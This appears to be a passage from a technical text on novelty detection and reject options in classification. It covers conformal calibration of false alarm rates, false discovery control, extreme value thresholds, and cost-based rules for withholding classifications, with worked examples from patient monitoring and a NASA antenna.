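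Newer neural methods have not clearly replaced the classical ones. *ICLAD* (2026) cites several studies in which deep models do not consistently beat strong classical baselines on tabular data, and *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) describes the isolation forest, nearest-neighbour distance, the local outlier factor and the one-class machine as still competitive. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown*, however, says the classical methods have trouble with complex patterns, many measurements and very large datasets.

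*Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization* (De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strength of classical methods such as kernel density estimation to locality, meaning that an input's score depends mostly on the training inputs near it. An input far from all of them therefore looks novel by construction. Many neural detectors instead learn to reproduce a fixed function of the input, such as the input itself, and treat a large error as a sign of novelty. Such a network can learn the function everywhere, including where there are no data. On one medical dataset, the AUROC of a network trained to reproduce its input peaked early and then fell by 0.128 as training continued, even though the training error kept improving. When the researchers replaced the network with a weighted average of nearby training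 inputs, the detector needed no training and matched established neural methods.

However, the AUROC measures only how well a method ranks inputs. A method with a high AUROC can still refuse far more normal inputs than intended if its threshold is wrong.

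## Setting the threshold and controlling false alarms

A designer who wants a false alarm rate of 5% might compute the estimated density at every training input and set λ so that 5% of those densities fall below it. The detector then refuses 5% of the training inputs, but it usually refuses more than 5% of new normal inputs, because fitting raises the estimated density at the training inputs.

This problem can be severe with a kernel density estimate, because a new input has no bump of its own to raise its score. Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs, each with ten independent standard Gaussian measurements, and the bandwidth is 0.56, about what Silverman's rule of thumb gives. A training input's own bump adds 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to its estimate, so every training input scores at least that much. A new normal input scores only 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ on average, about 1/22 of that. A positive quantity can reach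 22 times its average at most 1/22 of the time, so any threshold taken from the training scores refuses at least 95% of new normal inputs.

### Calibration on inputs kept out of training

The density estimate should be fitted on one part of the normal data, and the threshold λ chosen using the rest, the *calibration set*. Let n be the number of calibration inputs, and let the score of an input be its estimated density. The detector sets λ to the k-th lowest calibration score and refuses a new input if its score is below λ.

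Suppose the new input is normal. Its score is below the k-th lowest calibration score exactly when it is among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. Nothing in the fitting distinguished the new input from the calibration inputs, so if all of them come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. Hence

P(refuse a normal input) = k/(n + 1).

If scores can tie, the probability is at most k/(n + 1). With 999 calibration inputs, a designer who wants α = 1% uses the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. With 99 calibration inputs, the lowest score gives 1%, and the only way to get a lower rate is to refuse nothing.

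Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the rule in terms of a *conformal p-value*:

u(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the score of x) / (n + 1).

The detector refuses x when u(x) ≤ α. If three of 999 calibration inputs score as low as the new one, u is 4/1,000, or 0.004. This p-value is the chance that a normal input would rank so low, and it uses the density p(x) only as a score.

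The proof does not require an accurate density estimate, so any score will do, including the output of a one-class support vector machine. A useless score still gives the promised false alarm rate but misses most of the novel inputs. However, the scoring rule must stay fixed while it scores the calibration and new inputs. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that some widely used detectors, such as COPOD and ECOD, break this condition.

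Holding out inputs to set the threshold leaves fewer for estimating the density. An alternative is to split the data into ten parts, fit the detector ten times with a different part left out each time, and score each input with the detector that was not trained on it. This uses the data more fully, but the guarantee on the false-alarm rate is weaker than with a single split.

### What the guarantee averages over

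The rate k/(n + 1) is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. A designer who draws one set and uses it for years gets a rate that is fixed but unknown. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the score. For α = 1%, this gives the following spread:

| Calibration inputs | k | Range containing the true false alarm rate 90% of the time |
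|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 10 | 0.54% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100 | 0.84% to 1.2% |

The relative spread depends on nα, roughly the number of calibration inputs below the threshold, so keeping it small at a low false alarm rate takes a large calibration set. A smaller k makes the true rate more likely to stay within the target. With 999 inputs, lowering k from 10 to 6 keeps the true rate at or below 1% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

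That choice works for a single value of α fixed beforehand. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, for a chosen share of calibration sets, they are valid at every threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. These larger p-values cause the detector to miss more novel inputs.

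The guarantee also holds only on average across normal inputs. If 2% of a hospital's scans come from an old machine, a detector that refuses half of those and no others has an overall false alarm rate of only 1%. Localised p-values address this by comparing an input mainly with calibration inputs from similar circumstances, but they can do worse than ordinary p-values when there are few calibration inputs. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) therefore uses the new inputs as well as the calibration set to estimate what is usual in each circumstance.

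### Why most refusals can be false alarms

A low false alarm rate does not mean that most refused inputs are novel. Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel, the detector catches 95% of novel inputs, and its false alarm rate is 1%. A million inputs then contain 100 novel ones, of which the detector refuses 95, and 999,900 normal ones, of which it refuses 9,999. By Bayes' theorem,

P(novel | refused) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%.

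About 99 of every 100 refusals are false alarms because novel inputs are so rare, even though a refused input is about 94 times as likely to be novel as an arbitrary one. Catching every novel input would raise the share of refusals that are correct only to 0.99%. To make half of the refusals correct at the same detection rate, the designer would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500, and lowering the density threshold that far would usually catch fewer novel inputs. Whether it is worth refusing 100 inputs to catch one novel input depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

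### Testing many inputs together

When inputs arrive in batches, the designer can directly control the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false alarms among the refusals. The share counts as zero if the detector refuses nothing. In the example above, the false discovery rate is about 99%.

The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of m inputs and a target false discovery rate q, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jq/m, and refuses the first j inputs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs are novel and all 20 have p-values of at most 0.002. With q = 10%, the cutoff for the twentieth p-value is 0.002, so the procedure refuses all 20. About two of the 980 normal inputs also have p-values that low, compared with about ten below a fixed threshold of 1%.

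The usual proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent. If the calibration set happens to contain unusually low scores, every p-value in the batch is too large. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate still stays at or below q, on average over calibration sets, under this form of dependence. In a demonstration on space shuttle data, Hennhöfer and colleagues used 1,000 calibration inputs and a target false discovery rate of 20%. Of the refused inputs, 18% were false alarms, and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

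The same dependence invalidates Fisher's test, which combines the p-values to check whether a batch contains any novel input. When there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time in large samples. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%.

An expected rate is also only an average over batches, so the actual share of false alarms in one batch may be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides simultaneous upper bounds on this share, so an analyst can look at the results before deciding how many inputs to refuse.

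Detecting rare novelties this way still takes many calibration inputs. If one input in 10,000 is novel, a batch of 10,000 contains one on average. To refuse only that input with q = 10%, the procedure needs its p-value to be at most 1/100,000, and a conformal p-value can be that small only with at least 99,999 calibration inputs.

### The most unusual of m normal inputs

Extreme value theory can estimate smaller probabilities by extrapolating the tail. Stephen Roberts applied it to novelty detection in 1999, using it to judge whether the most unusual of m normal inputs would look as unusual as the input at hand.

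Let G(y) be the probability that a normal input has a density of at most y. If m normal inputs are independent, the probability that at least one of them has a density of at most λ is

1 − (1 − G(λ))ᵐ.

Setting this to 1% gives G(λ) ≈ 0.01/m, so λ has to fall as m rises. For a standard Gaussian, the thresholds are as follows:

| Number of inputs m | Accepted interval | Threshold λ | Chance of a false alarm if the interval stays at ±2.58 |
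|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.58 | 0.014 | 1% |
| 100 | ±3.89 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 63% |
| 10,000 | ±4.89 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | Practically 100% |

A reading of 3.5 is therefore novel on its own but unremarkable as the most extreme of 100. This reduces alarms, but a larger m also makes the detector miss more novel readings, and someone has to decide whether m counts the readings in an hour, a day or the life of the machine.

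The table uses the exact Gaussian tail. When the tail is unknown, a theorem by Fisher and Tippett limits the possibilities. If the maximum of m independent values, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution as m grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel for tails like the exponential, Fréchet for heavy tails and Weibull for tails that end at a finite limit. By a related theorem, all values beyond a distant cut-off approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*, which an analyst can fit to the tail without modelling the centre.

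These theorems apply to single numbers, but an input may have 50 measurements, as in jet engine monitoring. When the density has several peaks, an unusual input may also lie between them instead of far out. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, solve both problems by replacing each input x with its density, y = p(x), and applying the theory to y. This is a single number, and it is low between peaks as well as far from them.

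For two Gaussian measurements, G is simple. The density value of a random normal input is spread evenly between zero and the peak density, so the threshold for m inputs is the peak times 0.01/m. For a density with several peaks, there is usually no such formula, and the method proceeds in steps:

1. Fit a density model to normal data and compute y for a large set of normal inputs.
2. Choose a low cut-off u and keep only the values below it.
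3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the shortfalls u − y.
4. Multiply by the fraction of inputs below u to get the probability of any lower density.

A density cannot be negative, so no shortfall can exceed u. This leaves one parameter to estimate, and the fitted tail reduces to a power law,

G(λ) = G(u) · (λ/u)ᶜ,

where c measures how quickly probability runs out as the density falls. Suppose 2% of normal inputs lie below u and the designer wants a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If c = 1, roughly right for a Gaussian measurement, λ should be u/200. If c = ½, as for a Cauchy distribution, it should be u/40,000. The cut-off involves a compromise, because a higher u includes inputs that don't belong to the tail and a lower u leaves too few to estimate c.

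Unlike the conformal guarantee, these small probabilities depend on the tail continuing in the fitted form beyond the last observation.

### Patient monitoring

Clifton and colleagues examined a hospital monitoring system that applied a density threshold to four vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and systolic blood pressure. Its density model was a mixture of 400 Gaussians, fitted to about 3,500 hours of data from 150 stable patients in Oxford. The system alerted staff when −log p(x) exceeded a threshold that its developers had chosen by minimising errors on separate normal and abnormal data. In a later clinical trial in Pittsburgh, its alerts helped reduce the number of patients who deteriorated.

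The trial recorded over 18,000 hours from 332 high-risk patients. Clinicians marked about 43 hours, from 44 patients, as abnormal. About 16,000 hours came from patients who had no abnormal event. Under the density model, the threshold refuses about 1.5% of normal readings. If the real patients had matched the model, it would have raised 240 hours of false alarms in those 16,000 hours, more than five times the total length of the abnormal periods.

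Clifton and colleagues drew a million artificial readings from the Gaussian mixture model and compared the low-density ones with the low-density readings of patients who stayed well. The two distributions differed clearly. The model's tail was an extrapolation, as it is in other Gaussian mixtures. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted directly to the patients' low-density readings described them well, except at the lowest densities.

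Readings beyond the threshold were also distributed differently in patients who deteriorated than in patients who stayed well. This suggests that a second boundary further out could separate extreme but harmless readings from dangerous ones. The study doesn't measure how many false alarms such a boundary would prevent or how many emergencies it would miss.

The formula for m inputs assumes that the inputs are independent. Clifton and colleagues tested this assumption by counting records, which are readings with a lower density than every earlier one. Among N independent readings, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or only about 12 for 100,000 readings. In the patients who stayed well, the twentieth record arrived when the expected number was 12.3, with a standard deviation of 3.3.

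This is unsurprising, because three of the four vital signs were sampled about every 20 seconds, and a patient who slowly gets worse can produce a run of readings that are each more extreme than the last. Clifton and colleagues argue that their method is robust to this dependence between readings because the fitted tail still matches the data. That is a fair defence of the tail for a single reading, but it does not justify the step from one reading to m, since 180 readings in an hour are not 180 independent chances of a false alarm.

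### Controlling missed novelties

Calibrating the threshold on normal inputs controls only false alarms, because normal inputs contain no information about where novel ones fall. An unlabelled sample from actual use may provide that information if some of its inputs are novel.

Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, assume a clean sample of normal inputs and a mixed sample in which an unknown share π of the inputs are novel. With p0(x) for the density of novel inputs, the mixed sample has density (1 − π)p(x) + πp0(x). Dividing by p(x) gives

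mixed density / normal density = (1 − π) + π · p0(x)/p(x).

The right-hand side increases with p0(x)/p(x), the ratio the best possible detector uses. Any classifier that learns to separate the clean sample from the mixed one therefore also learns to separate normal inputs from novel ones, without labeled novel inputs or a guess at p0.

This works even when novel inputs lie where normal ones are most common. In the earlier example, normal inputs followed a standard Gaussian and novel ones followed a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.1. If 10% of the mixed sample is novel, the sample's density at zero is 1.9 times the normal density. A single novel input near zero would look normal, but many of them produce a noticeable excess of inputs there.

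Scott and Blanchard compared a thresholded kernel density estimate with a classifier trained on the normal and unlabelled samples. On a dataset where the novel inputs lay mostly in the tails, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.933, against 0.917 for the density estimate. On the splice dataset, where the novel inputs overlapped the normal ones, the classifier scored 0.946 and the density estimate scored 0.425, which is worse than guessing. Half of the unlabelled inputs were novel in both datasets. On a third dataset, where 10% were novel, the classifier scored 0.893 and the density estimate 0.824.

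The method is harder to use when novelties are rare, because errors in separating the two samples can grow by a factor of 1/π. If π is zero, the mixed sample contains no novelties, so the classifier has two identical distributions to separate and its answers are arbitrary. As a safeguard, Scott and Blanchard propose adding a small number of evenly spread artificial points to the mixed sample. The classifier then learns an ordinary density threshold if there are no real novelties, while any real novelties outweigh the artificial points.

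This procedure still fixes the false alarm rate and makes the missed novelty rate as small as it can, which may not be very small. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, reverse the roles. They fix the missed novelty rate and accept whatever false alarm rate results. For a threshold λ, let r₀ be the fraction of the clean sample that the detector refuses and rₘ the fraction of the mixed sample. If π is known, the fraction of novel inputs refused is

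rₐ = (rₘ − (1 − π) r₀) / π.

The algorithm computes rₐ for every candidate threshold and takes the lowest one at which rₐ reaches the target. If π is 10% and the classifier refuses 2% of the clean sample and 11.3% of the mixed sample at some threshold λ, rₐ is (0.113 − 0.9 × 0.02)/0.1, or 95%.

Both fractions are estimates, and dividing by π magnifies their errors. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missed novelty rate exceeds its target by at most ε if each sample contains more than

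½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

inputs. For δ = 5% and ε = 0.05, this is about 7,900 inputs when half of the mixed sample is novel, 315,000 when a tenth is, and 35 million when one in a hundred is. In simulations, much smaller samples were often enough, though with few inputs and a small π the detector tended to miss more than the target.

Guaranteeing that a detector misses few novel inputs can lead to many false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested an isolation forest on six standard datasets, treating some classes as novel and aiming to catch 95% of the inputs from those classes. The catch rate was very close to 95% on the two largest datasets, but the false alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85% across all six. The guarantee on missed novelties holds for any detector, as does the conformal guarantee on false alarms, but a poor detector meets it by refusing nearly everything.

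The algorithm also needs π, which the two samples cannot determine on their own. Counting some of the normal inputs in the mixed sample as novel would give another valid split with a larger π. The two samples do give a lower limit. If a detector refuses 1% of clean inputs and 5% of mixed ones, then, apart from sampling error, at least 4% of the mixed sample is novel. An upper limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a person who inspects some of the mixed inputs. Using this limit as π keeps the guarantee valid as long as the detector refuses at least as large a share of the mixed sample as of the clean one at every threshold. But when Liu and colleagues overstated π by at most one percentage point, the false alarm rate rose by up to 25 points.

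Future novel inputs must also come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, although their share may change, so a new kind of fault voids the guarantee. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) shows a similar weakness in methods that learn from labelled novel examples. One existing method did well while the examples resembled the novel inputs in the test, but as half of the examples became less similar to those inputs, it fell behind a method that ignored the examples. The paper's own method remained the best in most cases.

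### When normal inputs change

All these guarantees depend on future normal inputs resembling the calibration set. If a sensor ages or a hospital starts admitting more older patients, the false alarm rate can drift without visible signs. Suppose a detector refuses 0.5% of younger patients and 3% of older ones. With 20% older patients in the calibration set, its false alarm rate is 1%. If their share rises to 50%, the rate becomes 1.75%.

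One way to detect such a change is to bet against the p-values, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 while nothing has changed. The bet starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1/(2√u) for each new p-value u. This factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so the stake does not grow on average. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and three in a row multiply it by 125. The probability that a fair bet ever reaches 100 times its starting stake is at most 1%, so a stake of 100 is strong evidence of change. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that this bound does not automatically apply to p-values that all come from one fixed calibration set, because those p-values are not exactly evenly spread.

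If only the mix of normal inputs has changed, the designer can reweight the calibration set instead of collecting a new one. Each calibration input gets the weight w(x), the density of normal inputs now divided by their density at calibration. In the hospital example, younger patients get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The p-value becomes

u(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs scoring at or below x) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs).

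With the correct weights, the false alarm rate for a single input is again at most α. In practice the weights are estimates, so the guarantee is only approximate. If current inputs concentrate where the calibration set is sparse, a few calibration inputs receive most of the weight and the p-values become unstable. Weighting cannot correct for regions where the calibration set has no inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also loses its exact guarantee, though a modified procedure restores it when the weights are correct. In a simulated shift on the shuttle data, Hennhöfer and colleagues found that weighting brought the false discovery rate back under control.

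A harder problem is that reweighting can make the detector more likely to accept novel inputs. The designer usually estimates w(x) by comparing the calibration set with unlabelled current inputs, and Scott and Blanchard use the same comparison to find novelties. Where inputs are more common now than the calibration set predicts, their method treats the excess as novel, while reweighting treats it as normal. Both interpretations fit the two samples, so someone has to find out what the new inputs are before choosing a method.

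## Deciding when to withhold a classification

A designer can use calibration to set how often the system refuses normal inputs, but not to decide whether a false alarm rate of 1% is better than one of 5%. That choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, how harmful a refusal is, and how common novel inputs are. Once the designer has put numbers on these, they can calculate the refusal rule.

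### Chow's rule

Suppose every wrong classification costs 1 and every refusal costs r. If the system gives an input its most probable class, the expected cost is the probability that this class is wrong. It should therefore refuse when

1 − max P(y|x) > r,

where the maximum runs over the classes. This is Chow's rule for ambiguity rejection, and *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) credits the idea to work by Chow in 1957. It also explains where the threshold θ in Bishop's reject option comes from, since θ = 1 − r.

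Take the earlier two-Gaussian example, with centres at −1 and +1, and let r be 0.1. A system that never refuses misclassifies 15.9% of normal inputs, so its average loss is 0.159. Chow's rule sets θ at 0.9, which refuses the same 52% of normal inputs as before. The system now misclassifies only 1.8%, and the average loss falls to 0.070. Refusing about half of the inputs is worthwhile here because the classes overlap heavily and a refusal counts only a tenth as much as an error.

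With two classes, the rule has an effect only if r is below ½, because the larger of the two class probabilities is never less than ½. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) includes this limit in its statement of the rule.

### Adding an unknown class

Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. Smyth and Mellstrom (1992), in *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, dropped this assumption and designed a classifier that could reject inputs from classes absent from its training data. Smyth then set out the calculation with one extra class for everything unknown. That class needs a background density p0(x) and a prior probability π0, the share of inputs that are novel.

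By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an input comes from any of the known classes is

P(known|x) = (1 − π0) p(x) / [(1 − π0) p(x) + π0 p0(x)].

An answer y is right only if the input is from a known class and that class is y. Any answer to a novel input is wrong. The system should therefore refuse when

1 − P(known|x) · max P(y|x, known) > r.

The second factor is what an ordinary classifier computes, and the first needs a density estimate.

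Where the known classes do not overlap, the largest class probability is practically 1 and only the first factor matters. The rule is then to refuse when the probability that the input is novel exceeds r, and rearranging gives

p(x)/p0(x) < π0(1 − r) / ((1 − π0) r).

This rule puts a threshold on the density ratio, which becomes an ordinary density threshold if the background is uniform. Losses and priors determine the threshold λ, which a designer would otherwise have to pick by hand or from a false alarm rate.

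Suppose that 1% of the inputs in the two-Gaussian example are novel and fall evenly between −50 and 50, so that π0 = 0.01 and p0 = 0.01. With r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1/11 and λ is 0.00091. The system refuses inputs within 1.10 of zero as ambiguous and inputs beyond about ±4.28 as novel. The two kinds of refusal can also be costed separately:

| Policy | Average cost per input |
|---|---|
| Never refuse | 0.167 |
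| Refuse only beyond ±4.28 | 0.159 |
| Refuse only within ±1.10 | 0.079 |
| Refuse in both places | 0.071 |

Refusing ambiguous inputs accounts for most of the saving because the classes overlap so much and novel inputs are rare. The novelty threshold saves only 0.008, but a detector that caught every novel input and raised no false alarms would save at most 0.009. The threshold refuses only about 5 in 10,000 normal inputs, those beyond ±4.28.

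The use of an explicit class for everything else predates these papers. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) traces it to a 1975 rule by Minter, which accepts an input if the class of interest is at least as probable as "others". With a single known class, Minter's rule is the rule above with r = ½.

### An antenna with unknown faults

Smyth's application was a 34-metre NASA antenna at Goldstone, California, used to track spacecraft. A few faults in its pointing system were common enough to model, but thousands of others were possible. Each of these was very unlikely, but there was a significant chance that at least one would occur.

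The monitoring system summarised the sensor readings in 12 numbers every four seconds. A neural network estimated the probabilities of normal operation and three known faults, and a Gaussian mixture fitted to two of the 12 numbers estimated p(x). For p0(x), Smyth used a flat density between fixed bounds. A hidden Markov model, which assumes that the antenna tends to stay in its current state, combined the estimates over time. Smyth set its parameters by judgement, assuming that known faults lasted an hour on average, and that unknown ones lasted ten seconds and began about every 20 minutes.

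During a test, the system assigned some readings between the eighth and tenth minutes to the unknown class. They looked like false alarms until someone inspected the sensor data and found large transients of unknown origin. A version with no density model also flagged an abnormality, but diagnosed it as one of the known faults. Smyth also left some known faults out of training and then tested the system on them, and it classified them as unknown every time. A density model used alone detected unknown states about as well but was much worse at telling the known ones apart.

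The results show that the system could detect unfamiliar faults, but Smyth does not report how often it raised false alarms by assigning normal readings to the unknown class. The full system gave steadier estimates than the network alone, which Smyth attributes to the smoothing over time rather than to the extra class.

The weak point is p0(x), the density assumed for data of unknown origin, because Smyth calls choosing it "basically ill-posed". Dubuisson and Masson, among others, had instead thresholded the input density directly, but choosing the threshold is no easier. Smyth suggests assuming that π0, the prior probability of an unknown fault, is at least as high as that of any single known fault.

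A wrong guess for π0 or p0 has a limited effect on the boundary when the tails are light. In the two-Gaussian example, changing π0 from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the outer boundary from 4.28 to 3.44, and changing it to 0.001 moves the boundary to 4.92. Changing p0 by a factor of ten has almost the same effect, because the rule depends only on the product π0 · p0(x) and on 1 − π0. For a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, a tenfold change in λ moves the boundary by a factor of about three.

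### One density threshold per class

A designer can avoid guessing π0 and p0 by giving each class its own density threshold. Guan and Tibshirani (2019) describe this method in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* before proposing their own. For each class k, the designer finds the level set that holds a fraction 1 − α of that class. The system then returns every class whose set contains the input. One label is an ordinary answer, several labels mean the input is ambiguous, and an empty list means it is novel.

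In the two-Gaussian example with α = 5%, the set for the right-hand class runs from −0.96 to 2.96 and the set for the left-hand class from −2.96 to 0.96. Inputs within 0.96 of zero get both labels, those between 0.96 and 2.96 on either side get one, and those further out get none. For each class, 95% of inputs get the correct label, either alone or with the other label. This guarantee holds even if the classes become more or less common after training, which would change the class probabilities in Chow's rule.

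The drawback is that a single number, α, controls both kinds of refusal, and lowering it reduces refusals for novelty but increases refusals for ambiguity. α has to fall to 0.1% before the classifier refuses as novel only inputs beyond about ±4.29, which is close to the boundary calculated from the costs. The sets then overlap everywhere within 2.29 of zero, and 90% of normal inputs get both labels.

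Guan and Tibshirani point to a related weakness. Each class's set is built without using the other classes, so measurements unrelated to the class can make the sets of well-separated classes overlap. Take two Gaussian classes whose centres are 3 standard deviations apart. With one measurement and α = 5%, about 15% of inputs from one class also fall in the other's set. If nine further measurements have the same distribution in both classes, this share rises to about half, although the best classifier still misclassifies only 6.7% of inputs.

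Guan and Tibshirani's remedy is to minimise the average number of labels under a weighting μ(x) chosen by the designer, while covering 1 − α of each class. By the argument that led to the density ratio, the best set for class k contains the points where the ratio of that class's density to μ(x) is highest. If μ is large where other classes or outliers are common, the sets avoid those regions. They learn the sets by combining ordinary classifiers with conformal calibration, and the method needs unlabelled inputs from actual use.

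### Joint rules for ambiguity and novelty

An input can be both slightly ambiguous and slightly unfamiliar. Suppose it has a 94% chance of belonging to a known class and, if it does, a 94% chance of belonging to the leading one. The leading class is then correct with probability 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88%. If the maximum acceptable risk of error is r = 0.1, the system should refuse to classify the input, because the risk is about 12%. Separate tests for ambiguity and unfamiliarity would both accept it, because each risk is only 6%.

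The rule with an unknown class handles such cases, and rewriting it shows how. Let o(x) = π0 p0(x) / ((1 − π0) p(x)) be the odds that the input is novel. Then P(known|x) is 1/(1 + o(x)), and multiplying the rule by 1 + o(x) gives

[1 − max P(y|x, known)] + (1 − r) · o(x) > r.

The first term is the risk of confusing known classes and the second is proportional to the density ratio p0(x)/p(x), so the system adds the two and compares the sum with r. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) prove a more general version with three losses: ε₁ for refusing a normal input, ε₂ for classifying a novel one and ε₃ for correctly refusing a novel one. The factor 1 − r becomes ε₂ − ε₃, and the r on the right-hand side becomes ε₁. If the loss for classifying a novel input is ten times the loss for an ordinary mistake, the outer boundary in the two-Gaussian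 example moves from 4.28 to 3.44.

They also show that a weighted sum of the same two terms is optimal when nobody can state the costs and the designer instead limits the share of normal inputs refused and the share of novel inputs accepted. In an artificial example, a quarter of the inputs were novel and clustered on top of a known class. The system had to accept at least 70% of normal inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. No threshold on ambiguity alone could meet both limits. Thresholding the density ratio alone left an error rate of 15.7% among the accepted normal inputs, and the best weighted sum reduced it to 13.3%.

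Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the same form of rule and obtain Chow's rule and the density-ratio threshold as special cases. They also prove that thresholding the class probability alone can perform arbitrarily badly, because a classifier trained only on known classes divides all the probability among them. Suppose the true probabilities for one input are 45% for class A, 5% for class B and 50% for an unknown class. The classifier reports 90% for A. For a second input, with true probabilities of 70% for A, 30% for B and zero for an unknown class, it reports only 70% for A, although that answer is more likely to be right (70% against 45%).

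These results describe the best rule when p0 is known. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from normal data alone if novel inputs may have any distribution. Intuitively, normal inputs don't show where novel ones will appear. To get around this, they train a second classifier on an unlabelled sample from actual use, as Scott and Blanchard did for novelty detection alone.

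Using two scores has brought uneven gains in practice. Franc and colleagues tested their 2023 method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with similar photographs of other objects as novel inputs. They compared methods that accepted at least 80% of normal inputs and no more than 21% of novel ones. Thresholding the largest class probability gave an error rate of 0.68% on the accepted normal inputs, and adding a nearest-neighbour novelty score reduced this to 0.65%. Combining the class probability with a different novelty score brought no improvement over the class probability alone.

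In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds on the class probability and a second score instead of adding the two. They measure success by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of normal inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using the class probability alone gave an F1 of 67.4 when the novel inputs resembled the training images, and the best second score raised this only to 67.7. When the novel inputs were very different, the second score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2.

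These figures use the best possible thresholds for the test data, so a second threshold cannot lower them. In a more realistic experiment, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds with photographs as the novel inputs and then tested on handwritten digits. Two thresholds scored 26.0, and the better single threshold scored 24.9. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have scored 31.9. The wrong guess about novel inputs therefore lowered the score by 5.9, about five times the 1.1 gained from the second threshold.

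Better novelty detection can lead to worse decisions about when to withhold a classification. These decisions should catch both novel inputs and normal inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and a score that separates normal from novel inputs more cleanly may be worse at picking out those errors. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that this happens often, and that the ranking of methods changes with the share of novel inputs and how serious each kind of error is.

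### When "unknown" is itself an answer

A face recognition system responds to an unfamiliar face by answering that the person is not on its list, and this answer can also be wrong. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, therefore treat whether to trust the answer as a separate decision. A network turns each photograph into a point on a sphere. Each known person has a density concentrated around their own reference point, and unknown people have a uniform density over the whole surface. Because a sphere has a finite area, nobody has to choose bounds for the uniform density, as Smyth had to.

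If the system names someone, it may have accepted a stranger or confused two people on the list. If it answers "unknown", it may have rejected someone on the list. The model gives the probability that the chosen answer is wrong. When that probability is too high, the system can refer the case to a human reviewer or take another photograph.

This calculation can fail on a blurred photograph of a known person. The photograph's point may lie far from every reference point, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to "unknown" and the wrong answer appears unlikely to be an error. Erlygin and colleagues add a penalty when the network's estimate of image quality is low. Across nine collections of images, audio and text, their score was best or tied for best at identifying wrong decisions in every image and audio test and in most text tests. It requires labelled validation data to set the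 weights of the penalty and the three error probabilities.

Low density shows only that a measurement is unusual, whatever threshold is used. A measurement fault can cause low density as easily as a new kind of object can.

### An opponent who chooses the inputs

The rules so far assume that novel inputs come from a fixed distribution. But an intruder imitating a legitimate user, or a spammer evading a filter, chooses inputs the system is likely to accept. El-Yaniv and Nisenson treat this as a game. The designer knows the distribution of normal inputs and picks a refusal rule with a false alarm rate of at most δ. The opponent then picks a distribution of novel inputs that gets as many as possible accepted.

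Refusing the inputs of lowest density is not always the best reply. In one example, three possible inputs have normal probabilities of 6%, 9% and 85%, and δ is 10%, so the designer can refuse the first or the second but not both. If the opponent uses them 1%, 2% and 97% of the time, refusing the second catches twice as many attacks as refusing the first, although the second is more common among normal inputs. An intruder who has watched legitimate users will tend to behave like this, since common behaviour is the safest to copy.

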